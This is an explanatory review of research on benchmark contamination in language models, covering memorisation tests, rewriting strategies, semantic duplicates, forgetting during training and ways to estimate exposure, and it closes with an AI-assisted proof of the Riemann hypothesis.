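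The value of p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, even when averaged over puzzles of varying difficulty. Xie and colleagues found scores of about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people, which chance can't explain unless the edits also made the puzzles harder. They also found that, among puzzles the models had solved, the models generally failed the edited versions of training puzzles more often than those of unseen test puzzles. Harder edits alone would not explain this difference.

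LiMem was higher for logic-level edits than for most language-level ones. The trained models did better with new names and a new order than with changed logic, as would be expected if they were recognising the questions. A study that used only semi-factual edits would have underestimated how much these models had memorised.

Swapping the meanings of "knight" and "knave" was the exception. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's LiMem was about 0.8. A model that reasons correctly but keeps assuming that knights tell the truth would fail in the same way, so these results need not come from memory of particular puzzles. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models have a bias of this kind.

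### Memorising and improving at the same time

As training continued, Llama3-8B's LiMem rose, but the share of solved puzzles that it failed after an edit fell. LiMem can rise while this share falls because it also depends on how many puzzles the model solves. Suppose a model first solves 40 of 100 puzzles and fails 32 of those (80%) after the edit. Later it solves 90 and fails 54 of those (60%). Its LiMem has risen from 0.32 to 0.54, but the number of puzzles it solves in both versions has also grown, from 8 to 36.

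The models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. When Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no worked solutions, its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from almost zero to 52%. There are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so the model can't have stored them all.

When Xie and colleagues trained models only on wrong answers, Llama3-8B still improved but GPT-4o-mini did not. They suggest that Llama3-8B learned from the parts of each answer that were right. But if the number of people mislabelled in each answer was equally likely to be anything from one to all, wrong answers to five-person puzzles mislabelled three people on average. Some of the improvement may have come from learning what an answer should look like.

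A contaminated model can therefore fail many rewritten questions and still be better at the task than it was before contamination. A large drop in its score on the rewritten questions shows that some of its original score depended on exposure, but the model may still be able to reason about the problems.

### Testing the rewriting methods

Test builders also need to know which rewrites stop a contaminated model from benefiting. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, compared 20 rewriting strategies on five benchmarks:

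1. They ran three contamination checks on 14 models and kept the ten that passed every check on every benchmark. These had between 3 and 34 billion parameters.
2. They rewrote each benchmark with every strategy that suited it.
3. They trained each model on the original questions in two ways. Mild contamination was one pass through the questions mixed with 20,000 other examples, and intensive contamination was three passes through the questions alone.
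4. They recorded each result as 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and compared the lists of results.

Let M be the clean model, Mᴰ the contaminated model, D the original set and Dˢ the set rewritten with strategy S. R(M, D) is the list of M's results on D, and H is the share of questions on which two lists differ. Then:

Fidelity(S) = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, Dˢ))

Resistance(S) = 1 − H(R(M, Dˢ), R(Mᴰ, Dˢ))

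High fidelity means that the rewrite rarely changes whether the clean model is right. High resistance means that training on the originals rarely changes whether the model gets the rewrite right. Here is an example with five questions.

| Question | Clean model, original | Clean model, rewritten | Contaminated model, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
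| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clean model scores 60% on both sets, but its results differ on questions 3 and 4, so fidelity is 0.6. Contamination changes only the result for the rewritten question 3, so resistance is 0.8. Like SA-PPG, these measures detect changes that cancel out in overall accuracy.

The next table gives the average fidelity of some of the strategies, followed by their average resistance to intensive contamination. ITD adds a scenario before the question, changes the sentence structure, and replaces words with synonyms. On multiple-choice questions it also rewords the options. MPA does all of this, adds more wrong options, and shuffles all the options.

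| Strategy | ARC-Challenge (science) | MMLU | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K | RepliQA (invented facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 / 0.870 | 1 / 0.852 | 1 / 0.687 | 1 / 0.737 | 1 / 0.597 |
| Typing errors | 0.913 / 0.878 | 0.927 / 0.854 | 0.917 / 0.693 | 0.869 / 0.729 | 0.969 / 0.666 |
| Synonyms | 0.906 / 0.902 | 0.935 / 0.859 | 0.922 / 0.680 | 0.864 / 0.742 | 0.964 / 0.688 |
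| Translation into Chinese | 0.802 / 0.880 | 0.761 / 0.855 | 0.779 / 0.691 | 0.742 / 0.750 | 0.962 / 0.959 |
| ITD | 0.846 / 0.917 | 0.836 / 0.877 | 0.791 / 0.742 | 0.811 / 0.771 | 0.963 / 0.727 |
| MPA | 0.719 / 0.912 | 0.686 / 0.889 | 0.716 / 0.725 | 0.790 / 0.761 | 0.957 / 0.803 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.763 / 0.941 | 0.696 / 0.893 | – | – | – |
| New question analysing related ideas | 0.763 / 0.974 | 0.666 / 0.964 | – | – | – |

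None of the 16 strategies that preserve meaning had significantly higher resistance than the unedited questions on all five benchmarks. ITD did have higher average resistance on every benchmark, at both levels of contamination, but with only ten models, not all of these differences were significant.

RepliQA shows memorisation most clearly, because its facts are invented and a clean model can't already know them. Fidelity was above 0.95 for every strategy, probably because the clean models got nearly all the questions wrong in every version. If so, almost every result that changed after contamination was a recalled answer. Contamination changed 40% of results on the unedited questions, 27% after ITD and 20% after MPA, so the models still recalled about two-thirds of those answers after ITD and about half after MPA. These models behaved largely like recognisers, although contamination changed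 only 4% of results when the questions were translated into Chinese.

On the other benchmarks, some changed results may be unrelated to recall. Any further training alters a model slightly, which can change whether it gets borderline questions right. Sun and colleagues compare each model before and after training, so all these changes lower the resistance score. On GSM8K, resistance to intensive contamination was between 0.72 and 0.78 for every strategy, including translation into Chinese. One would expect this if most of the changes came from general instability. Training a third copy of each model only on unrelated examples would show how many changes this instability caused.

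Typing errors and irrelevant text barely raised resistance on MMLU or GSM8K. Because both closely resemble ThinkBench's noise edits, this result is further reason to doubt that those edits reveal much about memorisation.

In the four strategies that change the meaning, a language model writes a new question and its answer. Sun and colleagues tested these strategies only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where all four had significantly higher resistance than the unedited benchmark. The strategies' fidelity was lower, between 0.65 and 0.77.

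Both results could mean that the new questions are easy. If a clean model got every new question right, fidelity would equal its accuracy on the originals, and contamination could hardly improve its results. Consistent with this, fidelity varied little between the four strategies, from 0.655 to 0.696 on MMLU and from 0.728 to 0.766 on ARC-Challenge. The clean models' accuracy on the new questions would show whether they are easy.

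Low fidelity can also be a sign of faulty rewrites. One TruthfulQA question is "At what age can you vote?" The answer depends on the country. MPA turned it into a longer question about voting in the United States, where the age is 18, so the original answer became wrong.

None of the 20 strategies changed the numbers in an arithmetic problem or rewrote the full scenario, the main method in ThinkBench and GSM-SEM. The closest to full rewriting were adding a scenario before an otherwise unchanged question and writing a new question in a similar style about a different concept. The study therefore doesn't show how well new stories or new numbers would resist contamination, although the RepliQA results suggest that new wording alone would leave much of contamination's effect.

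### Learning a benchmark without memorising its questions

So far, contamination has meant training on the test questions themselves. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studied training on semantic duplicates. The paper counts a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question.

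To find out how common such duplicates are, they searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, using a 1% sample from its main training stage and all the data from later stages. A program picked out the training examples most similar to each test question, and a language model judged which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

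Standard filters miss almost all of these duplicates because they look for matching text. The researchers applied several developers' published methods to the duplicates they had found, and none removed more than 6.5%.

They then split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half. They tested it on the original questions from both the "seen" and "unseen" halves, and on a related benchmark.

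| Benchmark and training examples | Seen questions | Unseen questions | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), before training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), before training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
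| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP, before training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both seen and unseen questions. It barely changed when the researchers trained the model on examples that resembled MuSR questions but weren't duplicates. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, didn't rise either. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because accuracy improved on new questions from the same benchmark but not on a related benchmark.

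Such a model could have a score gap of zero. An unseen MuSR question is much like a heavily rewritten version of a seen one, since it sets the same kind of problem in a different story. The trained model does equally well on seen and unseen questions, so rewriting the seen ones would probably not lower its score. Training would have added 20 points to its scores on both the original and rewritten sets, so comparing the two would not reveal the gain. For the same reason, ThinkBench's comparison of old and new exams would miss any learning that carries over from one year's exam to the next.

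A model that follows a learned template also passes rewritten tests. Detecting this requires a different benchmark of the same ability, and TrueDetective, the one used here, was not ideal. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. The training examples also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so some of the gain on MuSR may come from learning how a better model approaches such stories.

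The other two benchmarks gave different results. On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates helped but semantic duplicates mostly didn't, and one kind lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. However, Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained about half of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, which compromised the comparison. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mainly with seen questions, as memorisation would predict. Semantic duplicates helped with both seen and unseen questions. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a related programming benchmark, by almost 12 points, a gain that is not shallow by the paper's definition.

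In a further experiment, they tried to add duplicates of the seen MuSR questions at a realistic rate. They used the rate found on MBPP, where about 40% of the 0.1% of training examples most similar to a given question were semantic duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, each of three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen questions than in a clean training run. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because accuracy in the clean run fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

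However, calling this "realistic" is generous. The rate came from simple programming exercises, and the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. They also duplicated all 125 seen questions at once, so MuSR made up 5% of the training examples.

### Forgetting

A model may forget a test question by the end of training, even if the question was in its training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions at chosen points in training and tracked their effect. They measured training length against the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per model parameter.

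When models were trained on the amount of text the Chinchilla guideline suggests, even a few copies of a question in that text raised scores. A model with 774 million parameters scored 49% on questions it hadn't seen and 65% on questions that appeared four times. But current models train on much more text than the guideline suggests (over ten times as much for Llama 3 70B). The researchers inserted some questions 144 times into a smaller model's training text, then continued training on new text. After five times the Chinchilla amount, the model did no better on those questions than on unseen ones.

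The gain from seeing the questions later faded in larger models too. Training OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, on four copies of each question raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After the researchers ran 13% of its remaining training, 87% of that gain disappeared.

For the largest models, Bordt and colleagues could only estimate forgetting from the training settings. At each training step, weight decay shrinks all the numbers that make up a model by a tiny fraction. The share of an update from step t₁ that remains at step t₂ is the product of (1 − γᵢλ) over the steps in between, where γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. From such calculations, they infer that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.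 They did not test this, and the estimate does not cover test questions in the other 90%.

Forgetting also depends on what the model trains on next. When the researchers repeated the same text instead of supplying new text, some of the contamination effect never went away. The effect was strongest for questions spread evenly through training. Popular benchmark questions may well be spread this way, since many websites have copies of them.

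The experiments by Xie, Sun and Spiesberger and their colleagues all put the test questions in the last stage of training, so no later training could make the model forget them. The effects they found are probably stronger than the same number of copies would produce early in the training of a large model.

### Estimating exposure in other models

A developer could measure how contamination affects its own model by planting some test questions in the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing these questions at random and inserting known numbers of copies. The developer can then see how the model responds to questions that were in its training data, estimate which others were also there, and correct the model's score.

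For each question, let c be the estimated probability that it was in the training data, q the estimated probability that a clean model would get it right, and y the actual result, 1 or 0. The corrected score is the average of:

c × q + (1 − c) × y

For example, if c is 0.9 and q is 0.4, a question the model gets right counts for 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tested this on pairs of models that were identical except that one had trained on test questions. Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate simple estimates of c. These estimates were almost perfect for questions with 64 or 256 copies, but little better than guessing for questions with a single copy. Single copies tend to have the least effect on scores, so this weakness may not matter much. The method avoids the problem that rewrites can be harder than the originals, but only developers can use it.

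Outsiders have to estimate exposure from how a model behaves. In the medical study *From Small to Large* (November 2026), models saw only a question's answer options and tried to reconstruct the question. The best models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest on 9%.

Every model did better on the questions it could reconstruct, but most of its correct answers were to questions it couldn't. Depending on the model, questions it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct made up 56% to 71% of the test, and questions it both answered correctly and reconstructed made up 7% to 25%. The larger of two models from the same company got some questions right that the smaller one got wrong. The larger models could reconstruct a smaller share of these questions than of the whole test, so their advantage doesn't seem to come from remembering more of it.

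The study treats the questions that a model reconstructed and answered correctly as the only ones that memorisation could explain. This goes too far because, as the researchers accept, a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a question was new to the model. A model might recognise a full question without being able to produce it from four drug names. It might also have trained on semantic duplicates, which would help it answer a question without helping it reproduce the wording. Conversely, a model that knows medicine well can sometimes use distinctive options to guess a question it hasn't seen. The results are good evidence that these models don't depend on recalling the test word for word, but weaker evidence about other effects of exposure.

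### A problem with no earlier solution

A model's training data can't contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859 when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks. A rewritten benchmark question always has an original that a model may have seen, but Claude can't have recalled this proof or recognised it in another wording. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, an expert mathematician, guided the work over a period of months, and Rubinstein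 (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof uses published results. Claude may well have recalled many of those results, as any mathematician would, but by Alpöge's account it also did much of the work of finding the argument that connects them. One proof doesn't show how often Claude succeeds on new problems, or whether it works out or recalls its answers to a school arithmetic test. But it does show, more firmly than any score on a rewritten benchmark can, that a language model can contribute substantially to solving a problem whose answer it cannot have memorised.
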